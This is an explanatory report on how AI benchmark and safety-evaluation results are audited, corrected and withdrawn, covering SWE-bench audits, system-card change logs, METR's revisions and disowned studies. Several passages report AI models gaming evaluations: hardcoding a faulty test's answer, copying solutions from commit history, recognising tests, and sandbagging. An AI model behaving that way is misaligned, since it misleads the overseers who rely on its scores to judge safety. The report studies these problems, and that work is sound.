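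OpenAI published that audit in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. An automated filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents with access to the project's code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task.

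| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Audit published | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks examined closely | 138 that o3 often failed | 286 that a filter flagged |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 by agents, 249 by engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% by agents, 34.1% by engineers |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. OpenAI chose the tasks differently for the two benchmarks, so the table does not show that the newer one has twice as many faults as the older one. Both shares could also be too low, since people examined only some of the tasks.

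The second audit also found tests that accept incomplete work. Suppose a task requires a search box that ignores both capital letters and accents, but the test only tries a word in capitals. Code that handles capitals but not accents would pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The February audit was unlikely to find such tests because it covered only tasks that a model often failed, and lenient tests mostly produce passes.

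The best score also suggests a problem with the benchmark. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. By the engineers' count, the minimum is 14.4%. Lenient tests can explain part of this, but not all, even if the model passed every task where leniency was the main fault. For the rest, the model may have guessed what the tests required or memorized the original solution. Some of the faults may also have been less serious than the reviewers thought.

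OpenAI wrote, "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro". It named no replacement this time, but advised developers to examine results on the benchmark carefully and called for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write from scratch.

OpenAI took back only its own advice to use SWE-Bench Pro, although the wording resembles a journal retraction. It hadn't made the benchmark and couldn't withdraw other companies' scores on it. A developer who switched to it in February and missed the July announcement would have no reason to stop using it. OpenAI also competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people use. That is a reason to want independent audits, but the pylint test is still unfair.

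### Papers withdrawn from arXiv

Authors withdraw preprints from arXiv for many reasons besides errors. Rao and colleagues used an AI model to sort the stated reasons across all subjects. About 40% (6,018) concerned critical errors. Another 3,143 papers were unfinished, and 2,843 had become part of another publication. A survey author who finds that a source has been withdrawn therefore has to read the notice to learn whether the results are wrong.

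Withdrawal notices often don't identify the error. Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, used an AI model to classify the notices for 6,018 papers with critical errors. The model classified only 2,190 as clearly specifying the error, and their manual check found some of those classifications wrong. Other notices gave little more detail than that the paper contained mistakes. If such a paper reports benchmark scores, readers can't tell from the notice whether those scores are wrong.

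Withdrawals are less common in AI than in some parts of mathematics. Rao and colleagues report rates of 1.3% for machine learning and 1.5% for computer vision, compared with 8.0% for differential geometry. This is only weak evidence that AI papers contain fewer errors, because a gap in a proof can invalidate a whole mathematics paper, while researchers who find one bad comparison in their AI paper can reasonably think the rest is still worth reading.

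Authors nearly always make the decision to withdraw a paper. arXiv's administrators can also remove papers for reasons such as copied text or personal attacks, but plagiarism and policy violations together account for only 270 cases. arXiv can also refuse a withdrawal if the authors' reason isn't appropriate, according to *Withdrawing an article*. In addition to its watermark, bioRxiv has since August 2023 added "Withdrawn:" to the start of a withdrawn paper's title in its records, so that the warning also appears in search engines and external indexes.

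### Corrections at conferences

The most prestigious place to publish in machine learning is usually a conference, not a journal. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the largest conferences have no proper way to correct the papers they accept. Unlike a journal, a conference has no permanent editorial board that can remove a paper afterwards. The conference can't force authors to withdraw a paper, and authors seldom volunteer, even when they admit a mistake. Critics can't attach a correction to the paper either.

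Criticism therefore ends up in places that a literature search won't find. In one of their examples, a paper claimed that a new training method beat the standard one. Another researcher found the comparison unfair because the standard method had been set up badly. He said so on Twitter but never wrote it up, because he thought the field wouldn't value such a publication. In another example, a 2014 paper on representing documents as numbers has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced.

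Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Reviewers would judge the critiques, the criticised authors could respond, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper. One objection is that conferences already accept important refutations, and one gave an award to a 2021 paper that questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to such work or have ties to the people it criticises. Refutations can also be wrong. In one case they mention, critics of a method for making image classifiers more robust later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims.

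Their evidence is mostly anecdotes, as they acknowledge, and some of these are about disputes they took part in. Their complaint also doesn't apply to every AI conference. The ACL Anthology, which archives the main conferences on language processing, has procedures for corrections, retractions and removals. According to its help page, *Requesting Corrections* (2025), a retracted paper gets a "RETRACTED" watermark on every page and a struck-out title, and the site stops supplying a ready-made citation for it. PMLR publishes the proceedings of ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* allows authors to correct a paper if the volume's editors agree, but describes no procedure for retraction.

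NeurIPS, another of the largest conferences, published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track. No major machine-learning conference appears to have adopted it since. The closest thing is a trial at NeurIPS 2026, which starts on 6 December. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites attempts to repeat published results, including failed ones. A separate journal reviews and publishes these papers, and their authors can present them at the conference. The track covers only claims published since 2025, so it would not have helped with the 2014 paper. The call also doesn't mention linking a failed replication to the original, an important part of the proposal.

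### How this differs from journals

Cambridge University Press defines a retraction as taking back an editorial decision to publish. Many AI results never involved such a decision. A company that announces its model's score on its own website is both author and publisher, and no editor can overrule it.

| Where the result appears | Who can declare it invalid | Where the notice appears | Does it mark the old result? |
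|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | The authors or the editor | With the article | Yes, on the journal's copy |
| arXiv | The authors, or administrators in special cases | On the paper's page | With a banner on the page |
| ACL Anthology | The Anthology, often with the conference's chairs | On the paper's page and in listings | Yes, with a watermark on a new copy |
| Mizan | Its makers | On the leaderboard and the certificate page | Yes |
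| MLPerf | A committee of chairs | In the results table's change log | Yes, in the results database |
| Companies' SWE-bench scores | Each company, for its own scores | Wherever the company chooses | Only if the company changes its page |

The two leaderboards handle withdrawn results at least as well as journals do. Each has an owner who controls the official list of scores, and each score has an identifier or certificate that connects it to any later notice. No one controls an official list of the SWE-bench scores that companies announce, and those scores have no identifiers or certificates. OpenAI could publish strong evidence against the benchmark, but had no way to attach it to the scores its competitors had announced.

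Even a clearly marked retraction changes only the official copy. *Requesting Corrections* warns that the ACL Anthology can't control how search engines and other users of its data handle a change, and that the complete conference volumes still contain the original papers. Reviewers in medicine have the same problem when they work from an old PDF.

### A proposal for deprecating benchmarks

San Joaquin and colleagues proposed a standard procedure in 2025, before either of OpenAI's audits. Besides saturation, leakage and labelling errors, they list four grounds for deprecating a benchmark:

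- **Statistical bias.** If nearly all the cases in a test of spotting anomalies are normal, a model can score well by calling everything normal.
- **Obsolete tasks.** Unscrambling letters, for instance, may no longer be a useful way to test reasoning.
- **Assumptions that no longer hold.** One popular test asks a model to find a single fact in a long text, but real applications often need several facts and some reasoning about them.
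- **Changes in meaning.** Words and labels can come to mean something different from what they meant when someone wrote the test.

The criteria set no thresholds and rely on precedents building up over time, as in case law. They therefore can't settle whether a benchmark with 16% faulty tasks should be repaired or abandoned.

The procedure for withdrawing a benchmark has three stages. Someone first assesses the benchmark, with input from its makers and users. They then write a report that gives the reasons for withdrawal, the version affected, a timetable, any alternatives and instructions for interpreting past results. Finally, they post a notice where the benchmark originally appeared and contact users whose evaluations may be invalid. If an outside body makes the decision, the benchmark's makers can appeal, and independent experts should take part in the review.

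San Joaquin and colleagues want outside bodies to have the power to deprecate benchmarks, because AI companies have little incentive to give up a test that makes their models look good. They suggest that the European Union's AI Office could keep a list of deprecated benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Companies that sell models in the EU would have to update their documentation by a deadline. This would address the main gap in the SWE-bench case by putting the warning next to the scores companies had already published.

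They illustrated the report with a fictional notice for the original SWE-bench, dated May 2025. In it, they declare old scores no longer valid for comparison and recommend switching to SWE-bench Verified. Nine months later, OpenAI asked everyone to switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro, and that advice lasted about five months. Their procedure would be safer if it required an audit of the replacement before anyone recommended it.

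OpenAI's February announcement partly meets this standard. It gave reasons, evidence and an alternative, but did not explain how to interpret particular old scores. A partial deprecation could have listed the 82 faulty tasks, so that anyone with a model's task-by-task results could recalculate its score on the other 418. The new score would be fairer to models that had failed because of faulty tests, but it could still be too high for models that had memorized the solutions.

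## How are AI safety evaluation results corrected or withdrawn?

Safety evaluations test whether an AI model could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a weapon, and whether it misbehaves when given the opportunity. Developers and outside evaluators correct the results, usually through a change log or a new version, but they seem to almost never formally withdraw them. A faulty safety test can do more damage than a faulty leaderboard because it often makes a model look safer than it is.

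### Where the results appear

Most safety results first appear in a system card, a long report that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic also summarises the main safety results from its cards on its Transparency Hub, so a wrong figure may need correcting in two places.

Outside evaluators such as METR publish their own reports. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and worked with it on risk assessments.

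Government institutes test models too, but the public often learns about the results from the developer. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has sections on tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI. Other results stay secret. In its card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic says that a US nuclear agency tests its models for nuclear risks but gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance. People outside the agency probably could not spot a broken question in those tests.

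Researchers also report safety results in papers, which they can correct by posting a new version. METR first titled the paper on its best-known measure *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It now lists the paper as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a narrower title that fits the tests better, but a copy on another website still has the old title.

### Change logs in system cards

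Many of Anthropic's system cards open with a dated change log, which makes corrections easy to follow. The clearest correction to a safety result concerns "Impossible Tasks", an evaluation of whether a model cheats when it can't succeed honestly. In one task, the model must write code that calculates integrals, but one of the tests expects 0.152621 where the right answer is about 0.8427. The model cheats if it makes its code return the wrong number in that one case instead of reporting the faulty test.

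The original Claude 4 card, from May 2025, gave wrong figures for this test. Anthropic published the right figures in its *Claude 4.1 System Card* four weeks before it corrected the original card on 2 September, so during those weeks its two public documents gave different results.

Most of the other corrections concern capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. The company had also trained it on the public test puzzles, and one chart showed scores on those puzzles. Anthropic admitted the mistake in the change log and replaced the chart with scores on puzzles it had not used in training.

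Some corrections come from better detection of cheating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 originally listed 83.97% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An improved check found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, so Anthropic marked them wrong and lowered the score to 83.73%. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists a similar correction, in which nine such answers lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%. In both cases, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so the scores for other setups may still include undetected cheating.

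Anthropic also updates a card when an outside evaluator revises its findings. It published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The next day, it corrected the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of that group's report. It also removed a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that had come from Opus 4.6.

These logs are more informative than many journal notices, since they often give both the old and the new figure. But copies that people already have don't include later corrections. An earlier version of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card is still online, and its change log stops on 10 February, before the BrowseComp correction. The Sonnet 4.6 card links to this old version, although Anthropic edited the Sonnet card on the same day it corrected the Opus scores.

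A change log also lists only what the developer chooses to include. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to company documents, counted 251 sentence-level edits to the Claude Sonnet 5 card in July 2026. Many only fixed spacing, punctuation or page numbers, and ConductAtlas found no apparent change to the safety findings. No one seems to have documented a developer changing a safety score without disclosing it, but a reader would have to compare the old and new versions to notice such a change.

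### METR's new estimates

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is expected to complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR runs each model on many tasks, then fits a curve:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

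In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons. It removed 15 of the original 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The removed and updated tasks generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors, or loopholes that let a model get credit without doing the work.

| Model | Old horizon in minutes (95% interval) | New horizon in minutes | Change |
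|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 | +11% |

Most of the new estimates are inside the old intervals, but the one for this version of GPT-4 falls just below its old interval. Estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up, so the estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the revisions mainly to the new task set and random variation between runs. It added new tasks while repairing old ones, so the table doesn't show how much the broken tasks had distorted the results.

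METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies no longer offered some of the others. Evaluators can rerun a repaired test only while the model is still available. METR kept the old estimates online under a separate version number.

METR made a second correction, to the curve, on 3 March 2026. Its software had penalised high values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, this moved the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing this shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The error had made the models look more capable, and potentially more dangerous, than they should have.

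METR then looked for other weak points and found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to a little over seven. Training-data leakage could explain such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects instead that the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem found in a few of them.

METR's live page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, lists the March correction among its dated updates. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

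### The Zurich persuasion experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich abandoned a safety-relevant study in 2025 over a lack of consent, not a known error in the data. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI-run accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. They didn't tell users that an AI had written the comments. According to the forum's moderators, some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor.

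The draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports that users credited 17% to 18% of the AI comments with changing their view under two of the three methods tested, and 9% under the third. They credited about 3% of human comments. If that is right, the models were already far more persuasive than ordinary users, which is potentially dangerous.

The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The moderators also asked the university to block publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university said it had no power to do so and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, a university spokesperson said the researchers then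 decided "on their own accord" not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* names the spokesman as Kurt Bodenmüller.

The draft became unavailable to the public within days, but Retraction Watch had saved a copy and put it online. No journal had published the study, so none could retract it, and the copy is still online without a formal notice.

There are two reasons to be careful with the numbers, though neither proves the result wrong or was why the study was abandoned. The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on because the posts were later deleted, which could bias the results if deletion was related to how the discussion went. They also randomly assigned posts only among the three AI methods, so the comparison with humans was not randomised.

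### Invalid results with no error in the data

A safety score can be invalid even if every task works and every answer is graded correctly. For example, a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in real use, or do badly on purpose at dangerous tasks (sandbagging).

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a blog commentary on the system card, thezvi reports that Anthropic noticed Claude Opus 4.8 more often mentioned being tested than other recent models did. Anthropic responded by also looking at internal use of the model and at simulated settings that it believed the model couldn't tell from real ones. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, so reading its reasoning underestimates the problem. The critique concludes that Anthropic is more confident in some of its verdicts than its methods justify, not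 that the model is unsafe.

Anthropic also repeated some of its behaviour tests on Opus 4.6 while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. If the model behaves worse with these suppressed, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have suppressed the wrong representations.

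The other cause is weak elicitation, meaning the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old software and the new. The estimated horizon of o3 was 94 minutes with the old and 78 with the new. Its success rate was also significantly higher with the old software, so the new software apparently failed to bring out some of its ability.

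In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, changing "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Tokens are the small chunks of text that models process. No score changed, but a low score is much stronger evidence of limited ability if the model could process unlimited text.

Evaluators try to avoid scores that understate what a model can do. Anthropic tests versions of its models without safeguards, so that they don't refuse dangerous tasks, and revises its prompts after failures. For Opus 4.6, it counted the best score from any version it had tested during training. Even so, a better method may later show that an old score was too low. That score was still correct for the old setup, so the evaluators may see nothing to correct.

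### Why a broken task reassures

Most of the dangerous-capability tests in the Claude 4 system card are what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. If a model scores below a threshold, Anthropic concludes that the model doesn't yet have the dangerous ability. A task that no model can pass therefore makes the ability look absent.

Suppose the threshold is 50% and a fifth of the tasks are broken in this way. A model that solves 60% of the sound tasks scores only 48% overall, so the evaluators rule out an ability that they should have investigated. They make the same mistake with any model that solves between 50% and 62.5% of the sound tasks. The developer has less reason to look for this fault in a safety test than on an ordinary leaderboard, because a low score on a safety test is good news for the developer.

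In its audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough to use. OpenAI uses capability measurements to inform decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links a model's dangerous abilities to the safeguards it needs. If coding tests reject good solutions, a model may seem less able to automate AI research than it is, and OpenAI might require too few safeguards. OpenAI doesn't identify any decision that went wrong for this reason.

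Anthropic used a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified to test Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for dangerous autonomy. It's unclear how many of the tasks that OpenAI found faulty in its February 2026 audit are in that subset. The audit doesn't appear in either system card's change log, though both logs run to 6 March. The faults probably made little difference to the decision on Opus 4.6, because the model had already roughly reached Anthropic's benchmark thresholds. Anthropic relied instead on a staff survey and on its impressions of how the model handled long, complex work.

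Some faults, such as leaked answers and lenient grading, make a model look more dangerous rather than safer. In 2025, Anthropic noticed that models could do well on some biology tasks by recalling or looking up published work, when the tests were meant to measure analysis of new pathogens. Failures on easy tasks can also raise METR's estimate of a model's time horizon, because they flatten the curve used to calculate it. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. But METR (2026) points out that broken tasks could lower estimates too, since if they capped scores at 98%, every model's horizon at 99% reliability would be zero.

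Developers can allow for such errors by treating a narrow pass as a fail. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic considered anything up to 2.8 times acceptable, but it judged the result too close to that limit and released the model with stricter safeguards.

### Why formal withdrawals are rare

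None of these cases involved a formal withdrawal of a published safety evaluation, possibly because serious errors are rare. Most of the corrections to Anthropic's scores were smaller than one percentage point, and METR's revisions mostly stayed within its stated uncertainty.

There is also no procedure for declaring a safety result invalid. San Joaquin and colleagues point to a lack of guidance on when and how to retire a benchmark. MLPerf and Mizan do have procedures for invalidating results, and both have used them.

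The lack of a procedure seems the more likely explanation, since METR had to remove or redefine almost a third of its tasks after reviewing them. Outsiders can't easily check how many other safety tests have similar faults, because evaluators keep many of the tasks private to prevent training-data leakage and avoid publishing dangerous information.

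## Do AI surveys and indices keep using invalid results?

Medical researchers find contaminated reviews by taking a retracted trial and searching for every review that used it. The same approach works in AI when the failed source is well known, as with two coding benchmarks. OpenAI asked everyone to stop using SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in July. Among the organisations that collect scores, one had already removed SWE-Bench Pro and another had switched to it. A third put a warning on SWE-bench Verified but was still using it in an index several months after OpenAI's audit.

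### Following the two coding benchmarks

Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself and publishes the scores on its benchmarking hub. On 19 November 2026, Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* was still online, labelled "Flawed" at the top. The label probably dates from around October, when Epoch AI announced the benchmark-auditing initiative that Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief*. If so, the scores stayed up without that warning for about seven months after OpenAI's audit.

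The rest of the page doesn't match the label. It still gives Epoch AI's earlier estimate that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, although OpenAI found serious faults in at least 16.4%. An older analysis by Epoch AI calls the error rate "relatively low". The page's change log doesn't mention the label, and its latest entry is from 6 March, so readers can't tell from it when Epoch AI changed its mind.

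Epoch AI revised its SWE-bench Verified scores on 12 February, eleven days before OpenAI published its audit, because it had upgraded its testing software and retested key models. The models scored significantly higher, so the old setup had understated what they could do. The default chart on Epoch's page now leaves out the older runs.

Epoch AI's statistical index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, also used SWE-bench Verified as of 21 September 2026, though Epoch AI may have removed it since. *Included benchmarks*, Epoch AI's full list of the benchmarks in the index, had 59 entries that day. They included MMLU, the knowledge test with many faulty virology questions, but not SWE-Bench Pro. The list should be accurate because Epoch AI generates it from the same settings it uses to calculate the index.

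Keeping a flawed benchmark in an index can be reasonable. Even OpenAI thought SWE-bench Verified had been a good measure of progress in its early days, and an index needs older tests to compare older models. The case for keeping SWE-bench Verified is weaker for recent models, because their scores are close to the maximum the faulty tests allow and some of them have memorised solutions.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI had audited it. Its Coding Agent Index averages three tests of AI systems that write and change code. The first version of the index, from May 2026, used a test called SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA. The second, from June, replaced it with a newer test, DeepSWE, according to the version history in *Coding Agent Indexの方法論*, the index's Japanese methodology page.

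The version history gives no reason for the change, but The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that it was made because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's commit history, the saved record of every past change to the code. The swap raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 points to 76, moving it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

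The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit organisation, took the opposite approach. In late 2025, when its dashboard was new, CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had beaten Gemini 3 Pro by 0.2 points on SWE-Bench. If this was the 500-task Verified version, the lead was a single task. OpenAI later found that at least 82 of the tasks in that version were faulty.

In the undated *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS then announced that the dashboard would use SWE-Bench Pro. Its stated reason was that models were nearing the top of the score range on older benchmarks, not that the old tests were unfair. CAIS ran the new benchmark itself and noticed the same loophole as Artificial Analysis. A model with command-line access could look up the solution in the commit history or on GitHub, which hosts the code.

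CAIS hid the history, blocked GitHub and kept the benchmark. It warned that other copies of SWE-Bench Pro might still have the loophole and that more powerful models might find new ones. These repairs make copying harder but don't fix tests that reject correct solutions, a problem OpenAI reported later. It is unclear whether CAIS changed its dashboard after OpenAI's July audit.

Stanford University's AI Index and the International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, are yearly publications that belong in the same comparison. It is still unclear how either has handled scores on these benchmarks since the audits.

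| Synthesis | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's hub | Labelled "Flawed" by 19 November 2026 | Could not be established |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Still included on 21 September 2026 | Not included on that date |
| Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index | Not included in any version | Removed in June 2026, before the audit |
| CAIS dashboard | Replaced by SWE-Bench Pro, date unknown | Adopted; response to the audit could not be established |
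| Stanford's AI Index | Could not be established | Could not be established |
| International AI Safety Report | Could not be established | Could not be established |

### Why nobody removed only the faulty tasks

None of these organisations is known to have recalculated its scores without the faulty tasks, which would be the closest equivalent to removing a retracted trial from a meta-analysis. Epoch AI could easily do this, since it already leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its systems.

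Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings on both benchmarks but not its verdicts on individual tasks. OpenAI described only a few examples of faulty tasks, so anyone who wanted the full list would have to repeat the audit. Without that list, a dashboard maintainer can remove the whole benchmark, attach a warning, or adjust the scores using an estimate of how many tasks are faulty.

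Epoch AI makes that kind of adjustment for FrontierMath, its own mathematics benchmark. An audit found errors in 42% of the problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026. Scores were higher on the new version, but models ranked similarly, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If a model has been tested on both versions, the Epoch Capabilities Index uses only the new score.

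For models with only an old score, Epoch AI divides that score by the highest possible score. Errors affected 43% of the problems in the three lower difficulty tiers, so the highest possible score there was 57%. An old score of 40% therefore becomes 40 ÷ 57, or about 70%.

The adjustment assumes that no model can get credit for a faulty problem. This assumption is reasonable for a math problem with a wrong answer key, because a model would have to make the same mistake as the key. The adjustment wouldn't work for SWE-Bench Pro, where it would raise the best model's score from 80.3% to 111%. Epoch AI applies it to benchmarks with a known error rate, but *Included benchmarks* doesn't say whether SWE-bench Verified is one of them.

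The index could also keep a bad score in use because it takes the highest score when a model has several on the same benchmark, for example because Epoch AI allowed more reasoning in some runs. This rule makes sense when a low score comes from a poor setup. But if the highest score is inflated, adding a more accurate, lower score may not change the index until someone deletes the inflated one.

### Scores that lose their warnings

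Epoch AI's label helps people who visit the hub, but not those who find the same benchmark in a slide or another paper. Ganhotra writes that papers and sales presentations keep repeating SWE-bench scores, which managers then take as evidence that a model is ready for use. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers that found external benchmark scores are now a routine part of choosing a model. He doesn't count how many papers or presentations repeat the scores, so his account shows how the problem arises more than how common it is.

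AI companies sometimes attach a warning to their own scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 has a footnote saying that its checks for memorisation had flagged some of the problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra objects that both companies kept reporting the scores. I think the notes are still useful, but they are lost when someone copies only the number into a table.

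Companies also report results on private tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or how it was checked. If some of its tasks are faulty, outsiders are unlikely to find out, and a survey could go on quoting the score indefinitely.

### The MIT study of AI and scientific discovery

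The clearest case of a disowned AI study concerns AI's effect on scientists' work, not a benchmark. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* on arXiv. He wrote that a US company with more than 1,000 researchers had introduced an AI tool. Teams using it supposedly produced 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations, as The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* summarises. If real, those figures would have been strong evidence that AI was already speeding up industrial research.

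The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper acknowledges in a footnote, became concerned about the research and alerted MIT, which began a confidential review in early February 2025. On 16 May, MIT published *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It did not disclose the outcome of the review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy, so readers do not know what was wrong with the data.

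MIT couldn't withdraw the paper because it was neither the author nor the publisher. It told Toner-Rodgers to ask arXiv for a withdrawal, but by 16 May he hadn't. MIT then asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn, arguing that its presence there might violate arXiv's code of conduct. It also contacted *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was already influencing discussions and forecasts about AI and science, though no journal had published it.

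At least two official bodies had cited it by then, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. The US Congressional Research Service cited it in a report dated 27 March 2025, and the European Central Bank cited it in a publication dated 1 April. Both documents appeared six to seven weeks before any public warning, while MIT was conducting its review or considering what to do about it. The two bodies were in the same position as reviewers who include a trial shortly before its retraction.

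MIT issued its warning less than six months after the paper appeared, whereas retracted trials in Xu and colleagues' cohort stayed in the literature for a median of 21.3 months. The warning still came too late for the two official documents.

Stanford's page doesn't mention a correction by either body, but it isn't meant to track corrections, so it is unclear whether they made any. The citations also don't show how much either document relied on the paper. *The Economist*, which had also cited the study, published an article about its failure on 22 May, six days after MIT's statement. A follow-up informs regular readers, but someone who finds only the original article may still miss it.

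### How reports, dashboards and indices correct themselves

A yearly report is fixed once its authors publish it. They can issue a correction or a new version, but many readers will learn of an invalid result only from the next edition, if at all. One-off documents such as those from the Congressional Research Service and the European Central Bank may never have a next edition. A fixed text does have the advantage that anyone can later see exactly what it claimed and which sources it used.

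The maintainer of a dashboard can remove a bad score the same day, but the old score may then vanish without explanation, and someone who has already quoted it may never learn why it changed. Artificial Analysis reduces this risk by numbering its versions. Someone who quoted 65 points for Codex with GPT-5.5 in early June can find out that the index later dropped one of its tests, but not why. Epoch AI's hub labels the benchmark with a verdict, but its change log does not date that verdict.

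Version numbers matter because these syntheses change often. Artificial Analysis issued six versions of its index between May and September 2026. The sixth uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work whose makers had removed problematic tasks and ones that had become too easy. On 21 September the Epoch Capabilities Index still listed Terminal-Bench 2.0, which lacks those repairs, so two indices can use different versions of the same benchmark at the same time.

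Correcting one score in Epoch AI's general index can affect other models' values, because Epoch AI fits all the data together and ties the scale to two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Correcting a score for either of those two could shift the values of all the others. Epoch AI also calculates a separate software engineering index, which requires only two benchmark scores per model. A flawed coding benchmark would usually have more influence there than in the general index, which uses dozens of tests.

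An advantage of an index is that one recalculation updates every value, but readers may not be able to tell why a value changed. The general index used 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and 59 in September. A model's value might have changed between those dates because of new benchmarks, new models or corrected scores. Epoch AI publishes the code, so a reader with enough time and the data from both dates could work out the cause. Most people who quote the index will not do that, but they should at least give the date they looked up the value.

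### No overall count

Nobody seems to have counted invalid results across AI surveys and indices the way Xu and colleagues counted retracted trials in systematic reviews.

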